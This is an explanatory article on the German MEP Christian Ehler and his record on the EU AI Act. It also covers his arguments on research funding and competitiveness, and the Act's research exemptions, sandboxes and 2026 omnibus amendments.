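# Christian Ehler on AI regulation and European competitiveness

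## Ehler's role in the European Parliament and the AI Act

Christian Ehler is a German politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2004. He belongs to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and the centre-right European People's Party group (EPP Group), Parliament's largest. He works on industry, research and energy, and argues that European rules should leave more room for research and for companies. That argument now applies to artificial intelligence because the EU has a general law on it, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Ehler held senior posts on research and technology while Parliament worked on the Act, but other members drafted it.

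### Offices and influence

Ehler came to politics from the technology business. Parltrack's *Christian EHLER*, an entry in an independent database of Parliament's public records, lists his career. He managed a rail-testing company in Berlin and Brandenburg from 1998 to 2000. He then managed Biotech GmbH, the company behind a biotechnology centre in Hennigsdorf, near Berlin, until 2010, and for the last six of those years he was also a member of the European Parliament. Over the same decade he chaired the Brandenburg branch of the CDU's small-business association.

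Ehler exercises most of his influence in Parliament through the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE). He has been a full member since 2009 and the EPP Group's coordinator there since 2019, after sharing the role in the previous term. Each political group picks a coordinator for each committee, and the coordinators meet before the full committee to prepare its decisions, especially which group will draft each report. Groups bid for reports with points that reflect their size, so the largest group's coordinator has the most points. Each coordinator assigns the group's reports to individual members, picks the "shadow" who follows a report that another group has won, and recommends how the group should vote in committee. A coordinator cannot change a text alone or compel colleagues to vote a certain way.

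A rapporteur has a narrower role, limited to one law, but more influence over that law. The rapporteur drafts Parliament's position, negotiates amendments with the other political groups' shadow rapporteurs, and leads Parliament's side in the trilogues, the closed talks with the European Commission and the Council, where the national governments sit. The committee and the full Parliament can overrule the rapporteur, but the rapporteur writes the first draft of much of the compromise wording.

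Parltrack lists Ehler as rapporteur on the programme implementing Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund for 2021–2027; on the Net-Zero Industry Act, which supports clean technology manufacturing; and on a report about the freedom of scientific research. Since November 2025 he has been rapporteur for the next Horizon Europe and for the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. The Brussels research firm EU Matrix ranked him sixth among all members for influence in 2026, mainly for his post as coordinator and the budget negotiations.

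Ehler's office closest to AI is the chair of Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). The 27-member panel commissions studies and holds workshops for Parliament as a whole, but it neither drafts laws nor votes on them. Ehler became vice-chair in 2019 (Kuljanic and Millar, 2019). According to EuChemS's *Christian Ehler is the new STOA chair*, the panel elected him chair on 10 March 2022 to succeed the Greek member Eva Kaili. It re-elected him on 24 October 2024. The European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament's Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024) gives the term as two and a half years, which runs into 2027, so Ehler still holds the chair.

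### What the AI Act requires

The Act classifies AI systems by use and imposes stricter duties on riskier ones. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety purposes, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

High-risk AI systems are legal but carry strict duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's third annex, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. A system on that list is exempt if it poses no significant risk and does only a minor task, such as tidying up data for a human decision, unless it profiles people.

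Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must meet several requirements before the first sale. It has to set up a process for finding and reducing risks over the product's whole life, check its training data for gaps and bias, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. A person must be able to understand the tool's output and override it, and the tool must be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The company then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark, and enters the system in an EU database. Outside inspectors mainly check AI in regulated products and some biometric systems. The employer who buys the software has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs, and tell applicants that the system is in use.

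Chatbots and deepfakes mostly require disclosure, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. Spam filters and most industrial software are subject to almost no new requirements.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The Commission proposed the Act without this chapter in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. *Generative AI* (García Higuera, 2023), a report on a STOA workshop, records that the institutions still disagreed in November 2023 about what to add. Yordanka Ivanova of the Commission explained at the workshop that the Council wanted model providers to pass on the information that users need to judge the risk of their own application. Parliament's draft went further, regulating the design of the models themselves. The final law includes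 elements of both approaches. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

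National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office enforces those for general-purpose models. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The maximum is the higher of the two figures, or the lower for small companies and start-ups.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its original timetable ran over three years:

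- **2 February 2025:** the bans, and a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they use.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties on general-purpose models, though the Commission's power to fine their providers came a year later.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the rest, including the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring.
- **2 August 2027:** the duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products.

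The AI omnibus, an amending law that the institutions agreed in May 2026, has since delayed parts of this schedule.

### Who drafted it, and what Ehler did

Parliament gave the lead on the Act to two other committees, internal market and civil liberties. Their draft report of 20 April 2022 names Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as rapporteurs (European Parliament, 2022). ITRE was an associated committee, which gives an opinion more weight than usual. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian colleague of Ehler's in the EPP Group, drafted the opinion that ITRE adopted on 14 June 2022 (European Parliament, *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy*, 2022).

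Maydell was an obvious choice to handle ITRE's opinion. The EPP Group's published conclusions on Parliament's earlier special committee on AI list her as the group's coordinator and the German member Axel Voss as rapporteur. Ehler was the EPP's coordinator on ITRE at the time, and coordinators ordinarily assign files, so he very probably had a say in who took the opinion. This inference from his office doesn't show what he thought of the text.

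Parltrack's *Activities of Eva MAYDELL related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 460 amendments under Maydell's name, which show what an EPP case for narrower AI rules looked like while the Act was still open to amendment. One would have classed a system as high-risk only if significant harm was to be expected in its sector and the particular use made such harm likely. Another asked for a "predictable and proportionate environment" for low-risk industrial AI, and a third would have kept fraud detection out of the high-risk class. The final Act does exempt financial fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, and its exemption for minor tasks has a similar aim to Maydell's two-part test, but these similarities don't prove that the provisions came from her amendments. Nothing in the record shows that Ehler shared her positions.

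Parltrack attributes 4,341 amendments to Ehler up to January 2025, many of them co-signed with other EPP members, but none of them are to the AI Act. They include 174 on the energy performance of buildings, 162 on corporate due diligence on human rights and the environment, 143 on the main Horizon Europe regulation, and 74 on the Data Act, which governs access to the data that connected products generate. The database may have gaps, but it does cover the AI Act, since it lists 460 amendments to it by Maydell. Ehler's closest earlier work is nine amendments to *Civil law rules on robotics*, a non-binding 2017 resolution in which Parliament asked the Commission for rules on liability for robots.

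Parltrack's *39 Plenary speeches of Christian EHLER* lists no title from a debate on the AI Act, although it runs from about 2021 to April 2024 and so covers both of Parliament's debates on the Act, in June 2023 and March 2024. Most of the speeches are about energy prices, budgets, industrial strategy and research. Ehler did speak in the debate on the Data Act, so he was not avoiding digital law altogether.

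Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, with the amendments printed in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It approved the final law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Amendment counts and speech titles do not show how Ehler voted or whether he explained his vote in writing.

### The 2021 amendment on AI and online content

Ehler's name is on one text about AI from these years, an amendment dated 2 February 2021, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act. Parliament was preparing a non-binding resolution on the digital single market and the use of AI for consumers. The culture committee, where Ehler was a substitute member, contributed an opinion drafted by the German Christian Democrat Sabine Verheyen. Parltrack's *1 Amendments of Christian EHLER related to 2020/2216(INI)* reproduces the text, amendment 45, which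 describes AI as an effective tool for enforcing rules on online content through automatic filtering and for keeping material offline after a platform has removed it. The amendment also warns that AI may threaten freedom of expression and media pluralism, and ends with the principle that "what is illegal offline is also illegal online".

Amendment 45 is probably weak evidence of Ehler's own views on AI, because most of its text appears to come from Verheyen's draft. Amendments in Parliament reprint the paragraph they want to change, so two rival amendments to the same paragraph help show what the draft said. The Social Democrat Petra Kammerevert wanted a person to take every decision to remove content, because AI could not reliably read context, according to Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Petra KAMMEREVERT related to 2020/2216(INI)*. Christine Anderson, of the far-right Alternative for Germany,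 wanted the text to describe a "dangerous" tool for censoring instead of an "effective" tool for enforcing rules, according to Parltrack's *5 Amendments of Christine ANDERSON related to 2020/2216(INI)*. Both reworked the sentences about filtering and fundamental rights, so those sentences were already in the draft. Only the closing clause about offline and online law appears to be new in amendment 45.

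The identical amendment, including that clause, also appears under the name of a French EPP member in Parltrack's *4 Amendments of François-Xavier BELLAMY related to 2020/2216(INI)*. At least two members therefore signed it, and it is unknown which of them wrote the clause.

The clause remained in the opinion that the committee adopted on 15 March 2021 by 29 votes to none, with Ehler voting in favour. Paragraph 13 of the official text (Slovenian version: European Parliament, *Mnenje Odbora za kulturo in izobraževanje*, 2021) includes the principle and balances it with a second one, that what is legal offline should stay legal online. It also says that human intervention is necessary because automatic systems cannot fully judge context, a point close to Kammerevert's. Parliament passed the wider resolution that May by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions. According to Parltrack's summary,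 the resolution asked the Commission to regulate AI comprehensively to prevent unfair or abusive use.

The amendment is weak evidence of Ehler's views on AI regulation because it concerns what platforms should do about illegal content, not how heavy the duties on AI developers should be.

### STOA's work on AI

Official accounts also credit STOA with influence on the AI Act. Filote and Furman (2024), in *Linking tech, science & policy*, wrote that the panel "played a crucial role" in shaping the EU's AI rules. The European Science-Media Hub, STOA's own communication platform, makes a slightly more modest claim in *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence*, saying that the panel's work fed into Parliament's discussions in preparation for the Act. Both accounts come from within Parliament, since its research service also provides STOA's staff. Neither names an article of the Act that can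 be traced to a STOA study. Members and their assistants quite plausibly read the studies, but it is hard to say what difference that made.

Some of this work also predates Ehler's time as chair. STOA's annual report for 2021 (2022) describes a new Centre for Artificial Intelligence, studies of deepfakes and biometric identification, and a June 2021 meeting at which the panel's international advisory board gave its views on the proposed Act. Kaili was then chair, and Ehler was one of two vice-chairs. The report's opening statements are by Kaili and Ewa Kopacz, the Parliament vice-president responsible for STOA.

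Under Ehler the panel kept AI on its programme, but other members led the main events. The Latvian liberal Ivars Ijabs opened and closed a workshop on generative AI in November 2023, in the last weeks of the trilogues. Speakers called for independent audits and investment in research. The Spanish Social Democrat Lina Gálvez chaired a second workshop, on AI in science, in April 2025. García Higuera (2025), in *Generative AI and scientific development*, reports that Gálvez announced a STOA study on open science and the effects of generative AI on exchange between scientists. Neither account of the two workshops mentions Ehler.

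Ehler wrote the preface to the panel's annual report for 2024, as STOA announced in July 2025. ERA Portal Austria's *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025) summarises the year's subjects, which ranged from textiles and alternative proteins to mental privacy and fishing technology. When the panel re-elected him in October 2024, two months after the AI Act entered into force, he said that scientific advice mattered more than ever because "we are regulating several transitions at the same time". He was speaking about regulation in general, and the statement that Filote and Furman quote does not mention AI. He singled out STOA's work on academic freedom as an achievement of the previous term.

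## Ehler's case for lighter rules and more research

Ehler spoke in October 2024 of regulating several transitions at once, without saying what that regulation costs. He discussed the cost over the next nine months, mostly in plenary debates on steel, chemicals, the EU budget and the Green Deal, the EU's programme of climate and environmental law. The small German party Partei des Fortschritts keeps an online collection of plenary speeches, including twelve that Ehler gave from October 2024 to July 2025. He does not mention AI in any of them. His argument is about European industry in general and applies to AI only by extension.

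### From productivity to lighter rules

Ehler told Parliament on 6 May 2025 that competitiveness means holding one's own against rivals through "a combination of price and quality". European companies lose on price partly because they bear costs that rivals don't, such as those of meeting stricter environmental standards, and partly because some rivals receive state subsidies. Governments can narrow those gaps, but he argued that European companies would still need to be more productive than their competitors, producing more from the same labour and capital.

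Ehler named innovation and a deeper internal market as the only viable way to make Europe competitive. Innovation cuts costs through better methods and raises quality through better products. A deeper internal market means fewer differences between 27 sets of national rules, so a company can sell across the EU without redoing its product and paperwork for each country. Ehler based his committee's budget priorities on this argument: a separate research programme of at least €200 billion, a fund to offset structural cost disadvantages, and money for the internal market itself.

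On 12 February 2025, Ehler told Parliament in German that Europeans feel over-regulated, and that this feeling weighs on entrepreneurs in addition to the money the rules cost them. On 11 March he said the Green Deal amounted to 14,000 pages of regulation, with 900 delegated acts still to come. A delegated act is a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. Parliament and the Council can block it but cannot amend it. Ehler directs most of his criticism at detailed rules like these. In February he called implementing rules on batteries and low-carbon fuels ideological and uneconomic.

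He gave no source for the two numbers, and a page count doesn't measure what companies spend on complying with the law. In the same March speech, he kept to the climate goal and asked only that the Commission write the remaining acts so that they do not stifle the economy. In other debates he wanted more intervention, including tighter quotas on imported steel and tougher action against dumping. He also supported the EU's carbon levy on imports, while asking for a solution for exporters. The lighter rules Ehler wants are mostly simpler implementing details and faster permits.

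Ehler himself has not applied this argument to AI, but it is easy to do so. Writing technical documentation and setting up a risk process cost a ten-person company nearly as much as they cost a large one, so the same duty takes a bigger share of its budget and delays its first sale. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly when products change every few months. But his point about the internal market supports the AI Act, because one European law spares companies from having to follow different national ones. Someone who accepts all of Ehler's premises could want a common AI law and object only to its detail.

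### The comparison with the United States and China

Ehler first compared Europe with the United States and China on research funding. In December 2018, as rapporteur on the programme implementing Horizon Europe, he called €120 billion the minimum needed to keep European industry competitive with them, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt their position on Horizon Europe programme*. The European Parliament's official record, *Programme implementing Horizon Europe* (2018), quotes him as telling members that the EU had set a goal of spending 3% of GDP on research and innovation by 2020, "and we failed".

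The EU was still failing four years later. *Report on the assessment of the implementation of Horizon Europe* (Ehler, 2025), which the industry committee adopted that February, put research and development spending at 2.24% of GDP in the EU in 2022 and 3.5% in the United States. Private spending came to 1.3% of GDP in the EU, 1.9% in China and 2.4% in the United States, so it accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the EU's gap with the United States.

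That counts against the claim that a particular EU research budget decides whether Europe keeps pace. The EU economy produces roughly €18 trillion a year, so raising research spending to 3% of that would take about €135 billion more a year. Raising Horizon Europe to €200 billion would add about €15 billion a year. The committee answered that EU money leads to other spending. Yet in the same text it regrets that the joint undertakings, the EU's research partnerships with industry, have not raised industry's research spending overall. The gap in private spending better supports the other half of Ehler's case, about the conditions for business, although it does not show that regulation causes the gap.

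By 2025 he was talking about the two rivals differently. In the February speech he blamed Chinese subsidies for distorting world markets and the American government for a new protectionism. In April he told a debate on energy-intensive industries that "America is not the best example for these industries". If subsidies and tariffs are hurting European companies, simpler European rules can offset only part of the damage, which may be why Ehler also asks for trade defences.

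### Checking the budget figures

On 22 May 2025 Ehler told Parliament that the current Horizon Europe had been designed for €120 billion and had ended up with €80 billion. Parliament had demanded the €120 billion, while the Commission had designed the programme for €86.6 billion. Agence Europe noted in 2018 that both sums were in constant 2018 prices. The institutions agreed on €95.5 billion, according to *EU budget and Horizon Europe discussions progress swiftly* (2025), a news item from the European Energy Research Alliance (EERA). That sum is in current prices, which include expected inflation. To allow a fair comparison, the figures marked "about" below are converted between the two price bases at 2% a year, the rate that EU budgets assume.

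| Horizon Europe, 2021–2027 | 2018 prices | Current prices |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | €86.6 billion | about €98 billion |
| Parliament's demand | €120 billion | about €135 billion |
| Budget agreed | about €85 billion | €95.5 billion |
| After the later budget revision | about €83 billion | €93.4 billion |

Ehler's €80 billion is therefore a little low but close. His committee's report understated the shortfall by comparing €120 billion in old prices with €93.4 billion in current ones. Parliament got about 70% of what it had asked for, but the Commission got nearly everything it had proposed, so the phrase "designed for" overstates the cut.

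The Commission has proposed €175 billion in current prices for 2028–2034, as the Council of the EU confirms. Ehler told the research news service Science|Business that this was the biggest jump in the history of the EU's research programmes. The proposal is 83% more than the current programme in cash terms, and nearer 60% more in real terms under the same 2% assumption.

### The Draghi report

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, extended the general complaints about regulation to AI in his September 2024 report to the Commission. He argued that Europe had missed the gains of the internet and risked missing those of AI. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He wrote that many of these laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent harms that may never occur. His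 AI example was the extra duties on general-purpose models trained above a computing threshold, which some leading models had already passed. He wanted less reporting, simpler data protection rules and access for AI start-ups to Europe's public supercomputers.

Draghi called the EU's research programmes bureaucratic and underfunded and asked for €200 billion over the seven years from 2028, as Table.Media's *Draghi report* (2024) summarised. He wanted people with a proven record at the frontier of innovation to run the programmes.

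Draghi went further on AI a year later, in a speech in Brussels on 16 September 2025, when he proposed pausing the next stage of the AI Act until its drawbacks were better understood. That stage covers high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, and its duties worried him. He said that the Act's first bans had caused no major complications and that the code of practice for general-purpose models had made companies' responsibilities clearer. Two months later the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which delays the high-risk duties. Ehler is not known to have commented on Draghi's call for a pause.

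Ehler did welcome the report itself. In a statement in IEU Monitoring's *EPP Group shares Draghi's wake-up call on competitiveness and single market completion*, he called it "a wake-up call to policymakers" and asked for a business case for European industry and a way to turn decarbonisation into a competitive advantage. His paragraph doesn't mention regulation or AI, and the demand in the same press release to "seriously reduce the regulatory burden" came from Andreas Schwab, the group's spokesman on the single market.

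A month later, in October 2024, he was more reserved. Table.Media reported that Ehler did not believe all of Draghi's proposals could be carried out, and that he doubted the "research union", Draghi's plan for member states to coordinate their research policies much more closely. Yet the committee report he steered the following February endorsed Draghi's view that governments should coordinate public research spending better at EU level. Judging by these two positions, Ehler seems to accept the aim but doubt that 27 governments will give up enough control to achieve it.

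Manon Aubry, co-chair of the Left group, objected that pursuing competitiveness "always risks lowering wages" and weakening environmental standards. Iratxe García, who leads the Social Democrats, accepted Draghi's diagnosis but wanted competitiveness to rest on well-being and social progress. Ehler's definition of competitiveness, based on price and quality, includes neither. He argues that productivity pays for social and environmental goals, and he said in March 2025 that Europe would reach none of them without it. But his definition does not settle García's objection, which is about who receives the gains.

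### Research without central steering

Ehler wants more public money for innovation but is wary of letting the Commission direct it. Before the Commission published its budget plans in July 2025, people in Brussels expected it to fold Horizon Europe into one large competitiveness fund. In *Strong signal for an independent FP10*, a press release on the committee's vote that February, Ehler opposed a "centrally managed superfund". (FP10 is the tenth framework programme, the successor to Horizon Europe.) In July he told Parliament to say no to "this dream of centralised steering of the European economy". In the end, the Commission kept the research programme separate but closely linked to the new fund.

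Ehler gives his economic reason in the draft report on the next Horizon Europe, which the European Parliament published in March 2026. He warns of "incumbency bias", a risk he takes from the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion's work on growth. Established companies know the officials, sit on the advisory boards and can describe their needs precisely, while the newcomers who might replace them have no one to represent them. If officials ask industry what a fund should support, the money will tend to go to improving technologies the established companies already sell. Ehler therefore wants research to have its own work programmes, separate from the industrial fund's.

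Under the draft, the Commission would still set broad themes and the budget for each. Councils of experts from science, industry and civil society would guide the joint research projects, and full-time expert teams would write the calls for proposals and follow the winning projects to the end. Each work programme would last three years and overlap with the next by a year, so that applicants could plan ahead. For the European Innovation Council, which backs risky start-ups, Ehler wants programme managers with the freedom of those at DARPA, the American defence research agency, who can commit large sums to untested technologies.

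The Commission objected that this would be costly to coordinate and would reduce its power to run the programme, according to EERA. It prefers to involve outsiders through an observatory for emerging technologies and a board of stakeholders. Incumbency bias is also a problem for Ehler's plan, since experts with a proven record may favour the fields in which they earned it. The draft relies on open calls and full-time teams to limit this bias, and the Commission's control of the budget would give some protection. Ehler is open to some political priorities. He told Science|Business that he expected Europe to unite behind larger missions in some areas, such as quantum technology.

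In the same interview he warned against the belief that paying for industrial innovation will automatically produce results. He wanted a clearer view of how far innovation can help Europe compete. That position is more cautious than his 2018 claim about €120 billion, and it fits the evidence on private spending better.

Ehler's definition of competitiveness might become law through the European Competitiveness Fund. He and the Romanian Social Democrat Dan Nica published their draft report on the fund in April 2026. According to Agence Europe's *ECF should support projects with Union added value*, the draft adds a definition of competitiveness, which the Commission's proposal lacked, and bases it on productivity. Ehler said that the case for spending in each sector should follow from that definition, because money "cannot be spread thinly across too many topics just to please everyone". The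 wording he and Nica agreed is broader than that of his May 2025 speech and includes a skilled workforce, quality jobs and lower energy costs.

The draft also comes closer to addressing AI than anything else Ehler has written on funding. For part of the fund's "Digital Leadership" section, it would replace detailed work programmes with teams of programme managers. The stated reason was that Europe cannot wait "18+ months for over-prescriptive work programmes" that no longer match the market when they appear. This complaint is about how the EU distributes money, though it would also apply to detailed AI rules.

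The industry committee voted on both laws on 10 November 2026. It backed the fund by 61 votes to 13, with 12 abstentions, and raised its budget from the Commission's proposed €234.3 billion to €264.35 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). Agence Europe's earlier figure of €410 billion appears to include Horizon Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that the committee asked for €200 billion for research instead of €175 billion. The EPP Group's headline for this was *Parliament delivers on Draghi with €200bn Research Programme* (2026).

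National governments have yet to agree to either sum. The Council's June 2026 negotiating position on Horizon Europe left the amount open and gave member states more say over priorities, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). Giving member states more say is close to the opposite of Ehler's expert-led model.

### The innovation principle

Some of those who want lighter rules support the innovation principle, under which officials preparing a law should assess how it would affect innovation before they adopt it. In *Horizon Europe* (2018), DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for digital companies, urged members of Parliament to reject three amendments that would have removed the principle from the Horizon Europe package. It argued that the innovation principle complements the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before science has fully proved it.

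Supporters of the innovation principle have a reasonable point. The public notices when a product causes harm, but not when a rule prevents a new medicine or company, so lawmakers may ignore that loss unless someone makes them consider it. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the idea came from a lobby group with chemical and tobacco companies among its members, and that it would give them a new way to delay health and environmental law. The two principles also differ in legal rank, because the EU treaties name precaution as a basis of environmental policy but do not mention an innovation principle.

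A company can usually quantify what a rule will cost it, but the harm the rule might prevent is uncertain, and the people it would affect haven't yet suffered it. If officials count only what they can quantify, their assessment will favour the company even when the risk is serious. Considering the effect on innovation need not weaken precaution if officials treat it as one factor among several. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems are precautionary because they apply before a system has harmed anyone.

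DIGITALEUROPE's statement does not mention Ehler. He was one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the Horizon Europe package, but that role alone does not show that he supported the innovation principle, and there is no known statement by him on it.

### Freedom of research, and silence on AI

Ehler has a much clearer record on academic freedom. After STOA elected him chair in 2022, he told Science|Business that the EU should anchor academic freedom more firmly in the treaties. He said the Bonn declaration, a statement by European governments on the freedom of research, was "not worth the paper" without means of enforcement. His main example was Hungary, which had forced the Central European University to move to Vienna. He wanted a regular review of academic freedom and a permanent European programme for researchers under threat.

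In a resolution of 17 January 2024 that followed a report by Ehler, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law protecting the freedom of research. He repeated the request in his 2025 report, and wrote in his 2026 draft for Horizon Europe that the EU's future depends on academic freedom in every country that benefits from the programme. Each time he was defending scientists against governments that close departments or drive out universities. He has not argued that product safety law or the AI Act violates their freedom.

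The Commission has linked research money to AI much more directly. Its paper *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) put the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at less than 5%, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Horizon Europe had spent more than €8 billion on AI since 2021, and the Commission added €108 million for a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute to pool computing power, data and researchers. A larger Horizon Europe could pay for more of this, so Ehler's budget demand matters for European AI whether or not he has AI in mind.

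Ehler has no known public statement on AI in science, Europe's shortage of computing capacity, or copyright in AI training. The EPP Group does have a position on copyright, which Axel Voss, Parliament's lead negotiator on the subject, presented in the group's *Clear rules for AI training on creative works* (2026). He argued that creators are entitled to transparency, legal certainty and fair compensation when companies train AI on their work. The group was asking for clearer rules and stronger claims against AI developers.

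## Research exemptions, sandboxes and the simplification of the AI Act

The AI Act does not cover most laboratory work. Its duties mostly begin when someone puts an AI system on the market or into use, and two provisions exempt research before that point. A company that needs to test its system on real people can use a regulatory sandbox or a separate testing procedure. In 2026 the AI omnibus opened real-world testing to more products and delayed the duties that apply after testing.

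### Where the research exemption ends

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that a university builds to predict protein structures for its own experiments is therefore outside the Act. Buying a commercial system for research doesn't exempt it, according to the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

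Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it reaches the market or goes into use, so it applies to companies as well as universities. A start-up can build and retrain a hiring tool in its own office for years without any duty under the Act. Other EU law still applies, especially data protection law, and the exemption does not cover real-world testing. The omnibus left both provisions unchanged, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

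The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention research. Eva Maydell, who drafted ITRE's opinion, told EuroTech Universities (2023) that research was presumably left out because the law covered products only once they reached the market. Maydell wanted the text to make this "implicit" exemption clear. At an event that year, Maydell described pushing in ITRE for the exemption, sandboxes and help for smaller companies (MedTech Europe, 2023). The case for these provisions therefore came partly from Ehler's group and committee.

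Research with industry partners is a difficult case because Article 2(6) requires a *sole* purpose. Suppose a carmaker pays for a university project and means to use the resulting model in its factory. The purpose is mixed, so Article 2(6) probably does not apply. Article 2(8) still covers the development work, but only until the carmaker starts using the model for its intended purpose. The Act treats a company's own use as putting a system into service, even if nobody sells it.

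A research model loses its exemption when it becomes a product. The Act's duties don't apply retroactively to the experiments, but the provider of a high-risk system needs to know where the training data came from, how the developers prepared it and what biases they looked for. A laboratory that kept no such records may have to reconstruct them or train the model again.

The rules are less clear when a university posts a model online for free. Free supply counts as market supply if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", which probably doesn't include sharing with other scientists. The answer is less certain if a company paid for the work or sells support for the model. It is also unclear how to classify software that reads live hospital scans in the background when no doctor sees the results. The software does not affect any patient's care, but it runs in a working hospital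 rather than a laboratory. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* warns that such blurred boundaries create uncertainty and potential for misuse. A company could, for example, describe an early launch as research.

### Sandboxes, testing and relief for small firms

Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A company and the authority agree on a plan that sets out the project's aims, methods and duration. The authority then advises the company on what the law requires, and can stop the tests if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot reduce. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which inspectors must take into account in the company's favour. The company remains liable for any damage to other people, but authorities cannot fine it under the AI Act if it followed the plan and their guidance in good faith.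 Small companies normally take part for free.

Ahern (2025), a law professor, raises the possibility that innovators will stay away from sandboxes. They may worry about confidentiality, the authority cannot relax the legal rules for them, and completing a sandbox does not give them a presumption of conformity. A company gets that presumption by following harmonised standards, the official technical specifications for meeting the law, and inspectors must then assume that the company complies unless they can show otherwise. A sandbox exit report only helps to speed up the assessment. The sandbox is therefore closer to supervised legal advice with protection from fines than to a zone with lighter rules, though it is still useful to a start-up that can't afford specialist lawyers.

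Article 60 also allows a company to test a high-risk system outside a sandbox. The company sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to respond. Silence counts as approval unless national law requires an explicit permit. The company must generally register the test and obtain the participants' informed consent, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Participants can leave at any time and ask for their data to be deleted. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. If the company meets all the conditions, the test does not count as putting the system on the market or into service.

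Article 60 originally covered only the uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit. The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends it to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

The same law gives more relief to smaller companies. They can use a short form for their technical documentation, which outside inspectors must accept, and can scale their quality management to their size. The omnibus extends both benefits to "small mid-caps", which ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, describes in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. ACT also lists priority access to sandboxes among the gains, but the final text gives mid-caps that priority only in a new EU-level sandbox and leaves priority in the national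 ones to small and medium-sized firms. Small firms also face lower maximum fines, but the main high-risk duties still apply to them.

### From laboratory to hospital to sale

Suppose a university spin-off develops software that marks suspected tumours on lung scans, and trains and tests it on stored scans. The company intends to sell the product, so it relies on Article 2(8) rather than the exemption for pure science, and has no duties under the AI Act yet. Data protection law already applies because the scans are health data. The company should start keeping records of its data and design choices, since it will need them later.

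The spin-off then wants radiologists to use the software on patients. This is real-world testing, so Article 2(8) no longer covers it. The company can join a sandbox or, since the omnibus, use Article 60, with the plan, consent and time limit described above. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also applies. It treats a trial meant to show that a device is safe and works as a clinical investigation, which needs an application to the national authority and an ethics review. Article 60 leaves those rules in place, so the spin-off probably has to satisfy both sets. Article 60 allows at most twelve months, which could be enough to study how accurately doctors read scans with the software, but not whether patients live longer. A survival study would fit better in a sandbox, where the authority can extend the project.

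Most of the AI Act's duties begin when the spin-off sells the software. Diagnostic software of this kind generally needs an outside check under the Medical Device Regulation, which makes it a high-risk AI system. The body that assesses the device also checks the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure, and the company can combine its documents. Both laws require risk management, technical documentation, quality management and monitoring after sale. The AI Act adds more specific duties on biased data, automatic logging and human oversight. The hospital, as a user of a high-risk system, has lighter duties. The spin-off reports most incidents under medical-device law alone, and uses the AI Act's channel only for breaches of fundamental rights.

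These high-risk duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, the spin-off can sell its software under medical-device law without meeting them. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy brief from October 2025, singles out the overlap between the AI Act and medical-device law as a problem for companies. The omnibus only partly addresses this overlap.

### What the omnibus changed

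The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The harmonised standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the Act, so the Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin only after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) welcomed the package as a whole but objected that this mechanism created new uncertainty for companies trying to plan.

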